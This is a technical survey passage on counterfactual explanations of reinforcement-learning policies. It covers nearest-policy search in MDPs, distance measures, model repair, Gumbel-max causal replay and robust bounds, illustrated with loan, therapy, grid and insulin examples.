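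In *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) note that a simple model can imitate only part of a complex policy, so it should get the most consequential decisions right. In financial trading, for example, whether to buy matters little while prices are stable but a great deal when they jump. Their method therefore rewards the simple model for taking actions with high advantages, as well as for staying close to the original policy's action probabilities. On some tasks, this worked better than plain imitation.

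The method assumes that the policy being imitated is an expert. Many actions that a lander scoring 50 seldom takes have positive advantages, and rewarding the surrogate for taking them could remove the faults that the user wants to understand. The risk is greater for a downward counterfactual, because its faults are the explanation the user asked for. Plain imitation, with more weight on states where the choice of action matters, would avoid this bias.

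It may be better to fit one simple model to the difference between the networks. A small decision tree could use the craft's position and speed to predict how much the probability of firing each engine changed. The fit would give more weight to states that contribute more to the change in return. The tree would not have to model how to land, so its errors would concern only the change. The user could check the tree by applying its predicted changes to the original policy and measuring how much of the gain in return they reproduce.

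## Exact answers when the environment's model is known

The lander's simulator produces sample landings but no formula for the return, so COUNTERPOL has to search by trial. Some simpler environments have a limited number of states and a known or estimated probability for every transition. A policy is then a table with one row of action probabilities per state, and its performance can be calculated without rollouts. A solver can find the nearest policy that meets a performance target and prove that no nearer one exists.

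Kobialka, Gerlach and colleagues (2025) solved a problem of this kind in *Counterfactual Strategies for Markov Decision Processes*. They start with a policy (which they call a "strategy") that ends in a bad state too often, and look for the nearest policy that keeps the probability of that outcome at or below a limit.

This is the same type of question as before, because a limit on the probability of entering the bad state can be written as a target return. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 when it first enters that state and 0 at every other step, without discounting. Its return is 1 if it ever enters the state and 0 otherwise, so its expected return is the probability of entering it. The new policy must satisfy the limit, so there is no need to tune the coefficient k, which COUNTERPOL uses to weigh the gap to the target against distance.

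### An impatient loan applicant

Kobialka and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented loan application. A client can apply at once or consult an adviser first. If the client applies without advice, the application contains an error 5% of the time. Of the remaining applications, the bank grants half and returns half for rework. A client whose application is returned can resubmit, with an 80% chance of success, or quit, which counts as a rejection. After an error, the client can consult the adviser or quit. After a consultation, the client can quit or apply, and the bank grants 90% of these applications and returns the rest for rework.

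| Where the client chooses | Original policy | Counterfactual policy |
|---|---|---|
| Start | apply 1, consult 0 | same |
| After an error | consult 0.2, quit 0.8 | same |
| After a consultation | apply 0, quit 1 | same |
| After a request for rework | resubmit 0.3, quit 0.7 | resubmit 0.86, quit 0.14 |

Under the original policy, a request for rework leads to rejection with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. An error always leads to rejection, because this client either quits at once or quits after the consultation. The total probability of rejection is

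$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.5 \times 0.76 = 0.411$$

The client wants to get this down to 0.2. If the probability of quitting after a request for rework falls to 0.14, such a request leads to rejection with probability 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.2 = 0.312, and the total becomes

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.5 \times 0.312 = 0.198$$

The probability of rejection is exactly 0.2 when the client quits with probability 0.145, so the published 0.14 is rounded. The client's probability of rejection is 0.41 rather than 0.2 because the client tends to give up when the bank asks for rework. Changing any other single row would not lower it to 0.2. Even if every error ended in a loan, it would still be 0.361.

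### Three measures of distance

Kobialka and colleagues measure the change in one state, Δ(s), by the amount of probability that moves between actions, the same quantity that ranked the lander's states earlier. Its usual name is total variation distance. After a request for rework, 0.56 moves from quitting to resubmitting, so Δ is 0.56. The researchers then combine the states in three ways:

- **d₀** is the number of states where the policy changed at all.
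- **d₁** is the average of Δ(s) over all states.
- **d∞** is the largest Δ(s) in any state.

The repaired loan policy has d₀ = 1 and d∞ = 0.56. Kobialka and colleagues report d₁ as 0.14, averaged over the four states where the client has a choice, but their formula divides by all nine states in the model, which would give 0.06.

The coin agent shows how much the choice of distance matters. Its calls are correct with probability 0.9 when its two coins agree and 0.1 when they differ. To reach a return of 0.6, its probabilities of a correct call in the four states must rise by a total of 0.4.

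| Distance to minimise | Nearest policy with a return of 0.6 |
|---|---|
| d₀ | raises one state where the coins differ from 0.1 to 0.5 and leaves the other three alone |
| d₁ | any way of adding 0.4 in total |
| d∞ | adds 0.1 in every state, giving 0.2 and 1.0 |
| average KL divergence | 0.256 where the coins differ, 0.944 where they agree |

Counting states treats a tiny change and a complete reversal as equal, so it favours a few large changes. The largest-change distance depends only on the biggest change, so it allows small changes in every state. The average-change distance grows by the same amount for each unit of probability moved, whatever the state, which is why many policies tie. KL divergence grows very little with the first small change to a probability between 0 and 1 and more with each further one, so it tends to spread a change over many states.

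The average also does not account for how often the agent visits each state. Only 5% of the impatient client's applications contain an error, but a change to the client's behaviour after an error counts as much as the same change at the start. COUNTERPOL's KL term instead weights each state by how often the current policy visits it.

If a policy always takes the same action in some state, replacing that action with another makes the KL divergence infinite, whereas the total variation distance is 1. Between two deterministic policies, d₀ is the number of replaced actions.

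Minimising only d∞, the size of the largest change, would give the loan client different advice. Kobialka and colleagues note that no policy can meet the limit of 0.2 if every change is below 0.51. A calculation by hand shows that changes of 0.51 are enough if the client quits less often in three states: after an error, after a consultation and after a request for rework. The largest change in this policy is smaller than in the one in the table, but the client would have to change three habits instead of one.

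The experiments minimise d₀ + d₁ + d∞, with equal weights. Each additional changed state adds 1 to d₀, whereas d₁ and d∞ can never exceed 1. In a large model, a few changed rows hardly affect the average, so the solver will almost always choose the policy with the fewest changed states and use the other two distances to break ties. This keeps the answers short, which helps a reader, but the solver also chooses one drastic change over two mild ones.

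### The optimisation problem

The solver's main unknowns are the new action probabilities π(a|s) and, for each state, the probability h(s) of eventually reaching the bad state from there. These must satisfy a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of one state through the values of the states that can follow it:

$$h(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s) \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, h(s')$$

P(s′|s, a) is the known probability of moving to s′ after action a. The value of h is 1 in the bad state and 0 in every state from which the bad state is out of reach. If β is the limit and s₀ the starting state, the problem is

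$$\min\; d_0 + d_1 + d_\infty \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(s_0) \le \beta$$

together with the Bellman equations and the requirement that each row of action probabilities adds up to 1.

The solver counts changed states using a variable i(s) for each state, which must be 0 or 1 and satisfy Δ(s) ≤ i(s). Any change in a state's row forces i(s) to 1, and the solver sets the other variables to 0 because it is minimising their sum. For the largest change, the solver minimises a single variable that must be at least as large as every Δ(s).

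The non-linearity comes from the Bellman equation, which multiplies π(a|s) by h(s′) when both are unknown. If the policy were fixed, the equations would be linear and easy to solve. The problem is hard because the new policy must stay close to the original. Without that requirement, checking whether any policy can reach a given performance level is easy. For discounted rewards, as *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) recalls, this check reduces to a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently.

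Kobialka and colleagues do not give a version for expected reward, but we can write one by replacing h with the expected return V from each state:

$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V(s')\Big], \qquad V(s_0) \ge R_{target}$$

This version also contains a product of two unknowns. *Bellman-Certified Rounding for Sparse Policy Deployment in MDPs* (2026) includes an example that shows the effect. An agent is stuck in a state that pays nothing, and a repair action would take it to a state that pays 1 at every step. If it takes this action with probability x at each step, its return is

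$$\frac{\gamma x}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma x)}$$

With γ = 0.9, taking the action with certainty gives a return of 9, but taking it with probability 0.1 already gives 4.7. An agent that fails to leave gets another chance at the next step, so the first small change raises the return far more than later ones.

The downward question reverses the inequality. This is safe with discounted rewards, because the equations for V have only one solution for each policy, but the equations for h can have several. If a policy stays in one state forever, the Bellman equation for that state becomes h(s) = h(s), which any number satisfies. Overstating h never helps satisfy an upper limit, but a solver could satisfy a lower limit by assigning a high probability of failure to a policy that never fails. Endless loops also complicate undiscounted rewards. *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric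 Markov Models* (2026) treats the expected reward collected on the way to a goal as infinite for any policy that might never get there.

### Why the problem is non-convex

In a convex problem, any mixture of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable, and a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall. Kobialka and colleagues prove that their problem is not convex in general. They take the Bellman equation for the start of the loan example:

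$$h(s_0) = \pi(\text{apply})\big[0.95\,h(\text{application}) + 0.05\,h(\text{error})\big] + \pi(\text{consult})\,h(\text{consultation})$$

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives a sum of products of two unknowns. A product xy curves upwards if x and y increase together, but downwards if one increases while the other decreases. A convex function never curves downwards. The proof computes the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives, which measure the curvature in five independent directions. They are −1, about −0.95, 0, about 0.95 and 1. Two are negative, so the constraint is not convex.

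We can also see this in the policies themselves. The repaired client, who applies at once and seldom quits after a request for rework, has a rejection probability of 0.198. Another client always consults first and then applies, but otherwise behaves like the original. This client's rejection probability is 0.1 × 0.76 = 0.076. Both are under the limit. If we average the two tables, the new client consults first half of the time, but after a consultation quits half of the time. Its rejection probability is about 0.413, slightly higher than under the original policy.

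This is a problem for gradient searches. Under the original policy, the client always quits after a consultation, so consulting slightly more often at the start makes rejection more likely. Applying more often after a consultation hardly helps, because the client seldom has one. The two changes work well together, but the gradient at the original policy gives almost no indication of this.

Such a search can also get stuck at a local minimum. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and we minimise the average change. A client who keeps applying at once can meet this limit by never quitting after a request for rework, consulting with probability 0.96 after an error, and then applying with probability 0.96. This moves a total probability of 2.42, and every small change to the policy either increases that total or breaks the limit. But consulting at the start with probability 0.93 and always applying afterwards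 also meets the limit, and moves only 1.93.

A solver for non-convex problems avoids this trap by dividing the range of possible policies into regions. For each region, it calculates a lower bound on the distance to any acceptable policy there, and it discards the region if it has already found a nearer acceptable policy elsewhere. When no regions remain, the best policy found is the nearest acceptable one, to within a small numerical tolerance. This can take a very long time, because the number of regions may grow exponentially with the number of states.

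Even when a proof shows that no policy is nearer, several may be equally near, as the ties under d₁ showed for the coin agent. The solver returns only one of the nearest policies unless the user asks for the others.

Kobialka and colleagues say the theorem rules out efficient algorithms, meaning ones whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but non-convexity alone does not prove this. For the largest-change distance, d∞, an efficient method probably exists. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the fact that the lowest and highest probabilities of reaching a state can be computed in polynomial time when the probabilities at each step may vary only within fixed bounds. One could fix the largest allowed change, compute the lowest achievable probability of failure, and adjust the allowed change until that probability just meets the limit. However,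 minimizing d∞ alone tends to change many states slightly, so the explanations would be harder to read.

### Asking for a second opinion

To offer users more than one option, Kobialka and colleagues run the solver repeatedly. Each new policy must meet the limit and stay near the original, but it also earns a bonus for differing from those already found. If D is the total probability moved between two counterfactual policies, summed over all states, their similarity is 1/(1 + D), which is 1 for identical policies and falls towards 0 as they diverge. The bonus is twice the determinant of the table of similarities. With two policies, that is

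$$2\Big[1 - \frac{1}{(1+D)^2}\Big]$$

An exact copy of the first policy earns nothing, and no second policy can earn more than 2.

We can try this by hand on the loan client, with the limit at 0.2. The first answer was to quit less after a request for rework. One candidate for the second is to consult first with probability 0.89 and apply afterwards with probability 0.89. Its distance from the original is 3.09 and its bonus is 1.82, for a score of 1.27. Another candidate is never to quit after a request for rework, which is much like the first answer. Its distance is 1.78 and its bonus is 0.47, for a score of 1.30. Lower scores are better, so consulting first narrowly wins. But if d₁ averages over the four states with a choice instead of all nine, the scores become 1.52 and 1.40, and never quitting after a request for rework wins. Whether users see an option that differs much from the first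 can therefore depend on details of the scoring.

### Experiments on recorded processes

Kobialka and colleagues built their models from four sets of records. GrepS contains customers' interactions with a service that tests programming skills. BPIC12 and BPIC17 contain loan applications at a bank. The fourth contains 10,000 Spotify listening sessions, and a session of fewer than 15 songs counted as the bad outcome. An algorithm learned the states and transition probabilities from these records. The answers are therefore exact for the learned models, but they describe the real processes only as accurately as those models do.

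For each model, the researchers generated ten random policies and tried eleven limits, from 0.0001 to 1. They gave the solver, Gurobi, one processor core and at most 30 minutes per case. For Spotify, they built ten models from random samples of each size, from 10% to 100% of the sessions.

| Data | States | Transitions | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GrepS | 64 | 76 | 0.01 s | 0.05 s |
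| BPIC12 | 129 | 288 | 0.79 s | 4.24 s |
| BPIC17 | 158 | 292 | 1.00 s | 5.01 s |
| Spotify, 10% | 5,703 | 11,342 | 56 s | 30 min (stopped) |
| Spotify, 100% | 14,860 | 33,266 | 494 s | 30 min (stopped) |

On the three small datasets, the solver found a nearest policy in 300 of the 330 cases and proved that no policy could meet the limit in the other 30.

The averages for Spotify are misleading. With limits of 0.4 or more, the random policies already met the limit, so the nearest acceptable policy was the original one, and the solver confirmed this within seconds. With limits of 0.1 or less, it found no acceptable policy for any of the models. The interesting cases were those with limits of 0.2 and 0.3, of which there were 200 for each sample size:

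| Share of sessions | Nearest policy found | Policy found, but perhaps not the nearest | Proved impossible | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0 | 188 | 2 |
| 20% | 7 | 9 | 143 | 41 |
| 30% | 3 | 17 | 120 | 60 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 6 | 194 |
| 50% to 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | all 200 at each size |

Kobialka and colleagues conclude that the method is efficient for models with up to 10,000 states and 20,000 transitions. For Spotify, that conclusion is based on only 20 cases in which the solver had to change a policy and proved that its answer was the nearest. The method works well for models with a few hundred states but is unreliable at several thousand. Some of the time-outs would be easy to avoid. A routine linear programme can compute the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve, which would identify the impossible cases before the slow search begins.

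The answers are much easier to read than a second neural network. Kobialka and colleagues turn them into written instructions. In their example from BPIC12, instructions for two states reduce the probability of a negative outcome from 0.64 to 0.09. After a cancellation, the probability of a follow-up call about the offer should rise to 0.89. After that call, the probability of sending back the offer should rise to 0.81, and the client should never cancel.

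For the three small datasets, the researchers also generated three diverse policies per case. They plot the distances from the original policy without listing the values, and report that these varied only slightly from the first policy to the third, although each one changed actions that the earlier ones had not. They also report that the distances grew as the limit became looser, until the original policy satisfied it. The minimum distance in any single case cannot grow this way, because a policy that satisfies a strict limit also satisfies a looser one. The diversity bonus may explain the increase, since a looser limit allows policies that differ more. Another possible reason is that the hardest cases have no solution at strict limits, so they appear in the plots only at looser ones.

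The experiments measure whether the solver can find an answer, and how fast. The original policies were random, so there was no learned behaviour to explain. Testing the instructions on users is left for future work.

### Repairing the model instead of the policy

Researchers in formal verification, who prove mathematically that systems meet their specifications, had worked on a similar problem for more than a decade. In *Model repair for probabilistic systems*, Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues (2011) start with a probabilistic model that violates a requirement, such as a limit on the probability of failure. They look for the smallest change to its transition probabilities that makes it meet the requirement, changing them only in states an engineer can control. They reduce this task to a non-linear optimisation problem.

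Model repair and counterfactual policies involve similar mathematics because fixing a policy in an MDP leaves only transition probabilities. But a counterfactual policy can change those probabilities only by choosing differently among the available actions, while model repair can change the environment itself. In the loan example, model repair could lower the impatient client's rejection probability to 0.2 by having the bank grant 79% of direct applications at once instead of 50%. This would make the bank more lenient but would not explain the client's habits.

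Model repair has the same computational difficulty. Chen, Hahn and colleagues (2013), in *Model Repair for Markov Decision Processes*, considered exact repair infeasible for MDPs. In 2015, Pathak, Ábrahám and colleagues proposed a method for large models that avoids heavy computation. *Sequential Convex Programming for the Efficient Verification of Parametric MDPs* (2017) gives a more efficient formulation that penalises the sum of the squared changes. Kobialka and colleagues suggest that similar approximations could speed up their own method, though the answers may then be only locally the nearest.

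Other papers differ in what they allow to change. *Model Repair Revamped* (2021) allows repairs to add or remove transitions as well as adjust their probabilities, and *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) changes the planning problem rather than the agent's behaviour. The closest forerunner of counterfactual policies is *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions* (2023), which studies games in which a player tries to reach a goal. It explains a losing strategy by comparing it with the nearest winning one. If distance is the number of changed decisions, the explanation is the shortest list of decisions the player would have to change to win.

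## The smallest change of actions in a single recorded run

Changing one habit made the impatient loan client much less likely to be rejected. But a client whom the bank has already rejected may want to know whether she would have got the loan if she had resubmitted. The answer depends on the circumstances of that one application, such as which clerk read her file, which average out over many clients. People similarly want to know which few actions would have changed the result of a crash or a failed treatment.

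### New luck or the same luck

Suppose 50% of patients recover with treatment A and 70% with treatment B. Switching everyone from A to B would raise the recovery rate by 20 percentage points. But if one patient took A and stayed ill, we can't tell from these rates whether B would have cured them, because we don't know whether B tends to fail the same people as A.

Let u be a random number between 0 and 1 that stands for everything unrecorded that affects recovery. At least three models fit the recovery rates:

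| How luck works | Chance that B would have cured this patient |
|---|---|
| A works if u is below 0.5, B if u is below 0.7 | 0.4 |
| A and B depend on separate random numbers | 0.7 |
| A works if u is below 0.5, B if u is above 0.3 | 1.0 |

In the top row, A's failure means that u is at least 0.5. B would have worked if u is between 0.5 and 0.7, which is two fifths of the remaining range. A trial that gives each patient one treatment cannot distinguish the three models.

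An MDP has the same gap. Its transition probabilities predict what happens on average after each action, but not what would have followed a different action on the occasion in the record. That requires a structural causal model, which splits each transition into a fixed rule and a source of luck:

$$s_{t+1} = g(s_t, a_t, u_t)$$

Once we know the luck u_t, the next state is certain. To replay a recorded run with some actions changed, we work out which values of u_t could have produced the run, then apply the rule again with those values. Several values usually fit the record, so the result is still a set of probabilities.

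Researchers in causal inference reserve "counterfactual" for this type of replay and use "interventional" for predictions about new episodes with new luck. By that standard, COUNTERPOL's counterfactual policies are interventional, because the algorithm measures their average return over new episodes. COUNTERPOL therefore needs no causal model beyond the MDP.

An engineer with a simulator can save the random numbers from a run and reuse them with one action changed. The simulator's code then serves as the structural causal model. Hospital records have no such code, so researchers have to assume a structural causal model.

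### The Gumbel-max model

Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, used a rule that Oberst and Sontag had proposed two years earlier, the Gumbel-max model:

$$s_{t+1} = \arg\max_{s}\big\{\ln P(s\,|\,s_t,a_t) + U_{t,s}\big\}$$

The score of each possible next state s is the logarithm of its transition probability plus a random bonus U, and the state with the highest score comes next. The bonuses follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, so each state comes next with exactly its transition probability in the MDP. In a replay, the bonuses stay the same and only the probabilities change with the action.

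The Gumbel-max model has a property called counterfactual stability. The outcome can change from the recorded one to another only if the new action multiplies the other outcome's probability by a larger factor than the recorded one's. Switching from A to B multiplies the probability of recovery by 1.4 and that of staying ill by 0.6, so B might have cured the patient who took A and stayed ill. For a patient who took B and stayed ill, switching to A would lower the probability of recovery and raise that of staying ill, so the model implies that A would have failed too. With only two outcomes, the model gives the same answer for the first patient as the top row of the table, a 0.4 chance that B would have worked.

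To apply the model to a longer run, Tsirtsis and colleagues draw, for each recorded step, 1,000 sets of bonuses that would have produced the recorded next state. They count how often each possible state and action would have led to each next state under these bonuses. This gives every step its own table of counterfactual transition probabilities. For the recorded state and action, the recorded next state has probability 1, so a replay with no changed actions repeats the record exactly.

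### A budget of changed actions

Tsirtsis and colleagues look for the best average outcome that can be reached by changing at most k actions. Since the random events in the recorded run are only partly known, their method produces a policy that chooses actions based on how the replay unfolds, and it never changes more than k of them.

They find it by dynamic programming, which solves the last step first and works backward. Let h(s, r, c) be the best expected reward from state s with r steps left and c changes still available. If a_t is the recorded action at that step and P_τ the counterfactual transition probability, then

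$$h(s,r,c) = \max\Big\{R(s,a_t) + \sum_{s'}P_\tau(s'|s,a_t)\,h(s',r-1,c),\;\; \max_{a\neq a_t}\Big[R(s,a) + \sum_{s'}P_\tau(s'|s,a)\,h(s',r-1,c-1)\Big]\Big\}$$

The left option is to keep the recorded action and the whole budget. The right option is to take the best alternative and use one change. When c is 0, only the left option is available.

Suppose our patient took A in two rounds and stayed ill after both. A recovered patient stays well, and each round that ends in good health is worth one point. With one change left before the last round, B yields 0.4 points on average. With one change and both rounds ahead, taking B at once is better, because it yields 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points on average, compared with 0.4 if the patient saves the change for the last round. With two changes, the patient takes B again if the first dose fails, and the expected total rises to 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 1.04.

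The calculation is exact for the given tables, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of actions, the length of the run, the budget, and the square of the number of states. It avoids the non-convex search that made the nearest whole policy hard to compute, because the state includes the number of changes already made. To find the fewest changes that reach a target return, one can raise k from zero until the expected return meets the target.

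### Seventy-three courses of therapy

The main experiment used records from a clinical trial of treatments for mild to moderate depression. Of the 77 patients who had received cognitive behavioural therapy, Tsirtsis and colleagues excluded four who had attended fewer than ten sessions. The state was one of five levels of severity, based on a questionnaire the patient filled in at each session. The action was the session's theme, which the therapist chose from a list of 11. Each session earned a reward of 1 to 5 points, with more points for lower severity.

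Changing up to three themes improved most patients' expected outcomes only modestly, and by more than 3% for a fifth of patients. Tsirtsis and colleagues concluded that most therapists' choices had been almost optimal in retrospect.

For one patient, whose expected outcome improved by 9.5%, the suggested changes clustered at three points in the treatment. The earliest was when the patient began to get worse after a period of recovery. At that point, the method consistently replaced work on changing thought patterns with behavioural activation, which encourages patients to resume rewarding activities. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the original trial found this sensible, because changing thought patterns is very difficult when symptoms are severe.

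That is encouraging, but it is one expert's opinion of one case. The data are also limited, since 73 patients with at most 20 sessions each provide fewer than 1,400 transitions for 55 combinations of severity and theme, or about 25 each. Therapists may also have chosen themes for reasons that the severity score does not capture, in which case the estimated effect of a theme would partly reflect the type of patient who received it.

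Tsirtsis and colleagues also tested the method on artificial processes with 20 states and 10 actions. Changing a few actions improved the outcome by a larger percentage when the processes were more random. But in these more random processes, the number of different explanations for a single run rose quickly with the budget k, so the researchers recommend a small k if people are to read the results.

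### When the replay leaves the record behind

Changing an action can take the replay to states far from any in the recorded run. In *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024) showed that the recorded run may then stop affecting the replay.

This is because the record shows only which state won at each step, so it carries information only about the bonuses of states that could have won. Suppose the recorded action could have led to states 1 or 2, while the replay has reached a situation that leads to states 3 or 4. The bonuses of states 3 and 4 played no part in the recorded step, so the record contains no information about them. Kazemi and colleagues proved that the counterfactual probabilities are then identical to the MDP's ordinary ones. The rest of the replay is an average prediction, although a reader may take it as specific to this patient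 or this landing.

They propose restricting the replay. A recorded step influences a counterfactual state and action if both could lead to the same next state. Requiring this influence at every step may leave almost nothing to change, so they require only that the replay can return to it within a set number of steps. Their algorithm works backward from the states that could have followed each recorded step and keeps the states from which such a return is possible. It removes any action that might lead outside this set, then looks for the best policy within the budget of changes.

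In a small grid world, the recorded agent fell into a dangerous square at step 3 of 11 and could not leave it. The replay could not do better when it had to be able to return to the record's influence within six steps, because every path that met this condition led back to that square. With a limit of seven steps, the replay could reach the goal and earn the highest possible return. Results were similar in a simulation of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For a patient who died, the replay improved only when the limit was loose, but for a patient who was still in treatment at the end, a limit of three steps was enough to find the best policy.

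A simulated epidemic shows how the restriction can rule out a useful explanation. The run began with one infected person, nine susceptible people and 20 doses of vaccine, and the policy did nothing for seven steps. In this model, vaccinating an infected person removes the infection, so giving that person a dose at the start would have ended the epidemic. Kazemi and colleagues report that this change became available once they dropped the restriction altogether. It is the most useful explanation of why the epidemic spread, and it doesn't depend on luck, because the disease can't spread when nobody has it. It may therefore be better to mark the point where the record stops influencing the replay than to forbid the replay from going past it.

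### Many causal models fit the same record

All three models of the patient's luck fit the recovery rates, and using Gumbel-max means choosing one of them for mathematical convenience. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) gives an example where the Gumbel-max answer looks wrong.

From state 0, the system moves to states 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the record shows a move to state 1. We want to know where the system would have gone if it had been in state 1 at that step instead. The MDP gives 0.4 for state 0 and 0.6 for state 2. Under Gumbel-max, the probability of state 2 rises to 0.65. Neither state was chosen in the recorded step, so neither can have had a very large bonus. This lowers the chance of state 0 more, because its lower probability means it would need a larger bonus to be chosen. But Lally and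 colleagues argue that state 2 should not become more likely in the replay, because it could have occurred in the recorded step and did not.

Instead of choosing another model, they calculate the lowest and highest counterfactual probability across all models that fit the MDP. With no further assumptions, the probability of state 2 in this example could be anything from 0 to 1. Ranges that wide are useless, especially over many steps. They therefore keep only models that satisfy counterfactual stability and a condition they call counterfactual monotonicity:

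- The recorded outcome must be at least as likely in the replay as the MDP would make it.
- An outcome that was possible but did not occur must be no more likely in the replay than the MDP would make it.

In the example, these assumptions leave only the values 0.4 and 0.6. For the patient who took A, the chance that B would have worked now lies between 0.4 and 0.7, instead of between 0.4 and 1. The assumptions rule out the model in which B works best where A fails. Ruling it out could be wrong if, for example, the treatments suit people with opposite genetic traits.

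The ranges also show that the loss of influence is a feature of Gumbel-max, and that the record might still matter under another causal model. Suppose the recorded outcome had a probability of 0.5, and an outcome that was impossible in the record has a probability of 0.6 in the replayed situation. Gumbel-max keeps that probability at 0.6, so the record has no effect, but across all the allowed models it can be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.

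Earlier methods for finding such ranges solved an optimisation problem that grows exponentially with the size of the MDP. Lally and colleagues derive formulas that give the ranges directly, and report that their method was 4 to 251 times faster than sampling from Gumbel-max. They then choose the policy with the highest worst-case expected return within these ranges.

### The fewest changes that work in the worst case

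So far, this section has treated the transition probabilities as known, but in practice they are estimated from limited data. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) replaces each probability with a confidence interval. In the paper's experiments, the intervals contain all the true probabilities at once with at least 90% confidence. The paper then extends the formulas to every MDP whose probabilities lie within the intervals, and to every causal model that fits such an MDP and meets the two assumptions.

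For a recorded run that earned less than some target, the method looks for the smallest number of changed actions that raises the expected return to the target even in the worst case. It uses the same dynamic programme with a budget of changes, but assumes the least favourable probabilities in the ranges at each step. The budget starts at zero and increases until the worst-case expected return reaches the target. Because this guarantee applies to the average return, some replays can still fall short.

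In one recorded run, on a four-by-four grid with a fire in the middle and the goal in the far corner, the agent walked into the fire. With one change allowed, the method replaced the second action with a move back towards the start. Most replays then avoided the fire, but none reached the goal. With two changes allowed, the method kept the second action and corrected the one that had led into the fire, and over 60% of replays reached the goal. These figures come from a causal model that the researchers chose to be as unfavourable as possible.

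The answer again depends on the foil. One action explains why the agent burned rather than survived, and a different one explains why it burned rather than reached the goal. A user who saw only the answer for one change could not find the answer for two by adding another change to it.

### How much the robust answers differ from Gumbel-max

Lally and colleagues tested the method on two versions of the grid, a frozen lake with holes, the sepsis simulation, and an aircraft that must avoid another. They recorded 100 runs of a policy that acted at random half the time, and estimated the probabilities from 100,000 simulated runs. For four of the tasks, they compared the worst-case returns of different counterfactual policies, each of which could change all but one of the recorded actions:

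| Task | Robust policy, true probabilities | Robust policy, estimated probabilities | Gumbel-max, estimated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, moves succeed 90% of the time | 283 | 283 | 227 |
| Grid, moves succeed 40% of the time | −21.1 | −21.9 | −56.6 |
| Frozen lake | 34.7 | 34.6 | −4.8 |
| Aircraft | −11.1 | −24.6 | −78.3 |

Estimating the probabilities from data only slightly reduced the performance of the robust policies, except on the aircraft task. Gumbel-max did worse on all four tasks, but the comparison favours the robust method because policies are scored by their worst case, which only the robust method is designed for. The table shows how much a user could lose if Gumbel-max is the wrong model, not how much they would lose on average.

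Gumbel-max also often needed fewer changes than the robust method to reach a target, particularly on the more reliable grid and the aircraft task. This is expected because a guarantee for many models is usually harder to meet than one for a single model. The smaller number could be correct if luck works as Gumbel-max assumes. But nobody can check that assumption from the records, so a user who relies on the smaller number may conclude that one different action would have prevented a failure when two were necessary.

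More data can't remove this uncertainty. In another test on the more reliable grid, Lally and colleagues calculated lower and upper limits on the return that an optimal policy would have earned in each recorded run. The optimal policy's true average return over new episodes is 333, so the average lower limit should be below 333 and the average upper limit above it.

| Source of the transition probabilities | Average lower limit | Average upper limit |
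|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated runs | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 simulated runs | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 simulated runs | 241 | 389 |
| True probabilities | 249 | 387 |

Even with perfect knowledge of the probabilities, a gap of 138 points remains. On the grid where moves usually fail, the gap is 294, from −192 to 102, because luck has more influence there. Part of each gap may be an artefact of the method. It bounds each probability separately, so its worst case may combine values that no single causal model could produce.

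Lally and colleagues also define the downward question for a run that succeeded. They look for the fewest changes to its actions that would have brought the return below the target, even in the best case that the ranges allow. The recorded actions that these changes replace are the ones responsible for the success. Their experiments cover only the upward question.

Lally and colleagues compare their answers with what philosophers and computer scientists call actual causes. A set of actions is an actual cause of an outcome if changing them, with the other actions fixed, would have changed the outcome, and changing only some of them would not have been enough. Identifying an actual cause requires knowing the causal model and how chance events turned out in the run. Lally and colleagues know neither, so they settle for changes that work on average under every model they allow.

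### Small changes to continuous actions

Counting changed actions makes little sense for insulin doses or engine throttles, because a slightly different dose at every step would count as changing everything. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* measures the size of each change instead. For recorded actions a_t and alternatives a′_t, the distance is

$$D = \sum_t \frac{|a_t - a'_t|}{|a_t| + \delta}$$

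where δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Doubling a small dose therefore counts about as much as doubling a large one. The aim is the smallest distance that gives a higher return than the recorded run.

Taken literally, this condition allows a tiny change that gains almost nothing. In practice, the researchers maximise the expected return minus λ times the distance, with λ = 1 in the diabetes experiments. Like k in COUNTERPOL, λ sets how much distance counts, but this method has no target return. The researchers train a single policy to produce alternatives for a whole set of recorded runs, and it receives the distance penalty only at the end of each run. One of them notes in an AIhub article, *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025), that this may give the policy too little guidance in long tasks.

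One example covers an hour of treatment for type 1 diabetes, with a dose every three minutes and rewards for keeping blood glucose in a healthy range. The reward was 12.8 for the recorded doses and 13.7 for the best of three alternatives, which was at a distance of 1.13 from the recording. This alternative also followed a rule to give 0.03 units of insulin whenever glucose fell below 100 mg/dL. Users can impose such rules for chosen states, and the method then looks for changes only in the other states.

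The method uses no structural causal model. Each alternative starts from the recorded run's initial state, but the random events that follow are new. A higher return may therefore come from better actions or from better luck.

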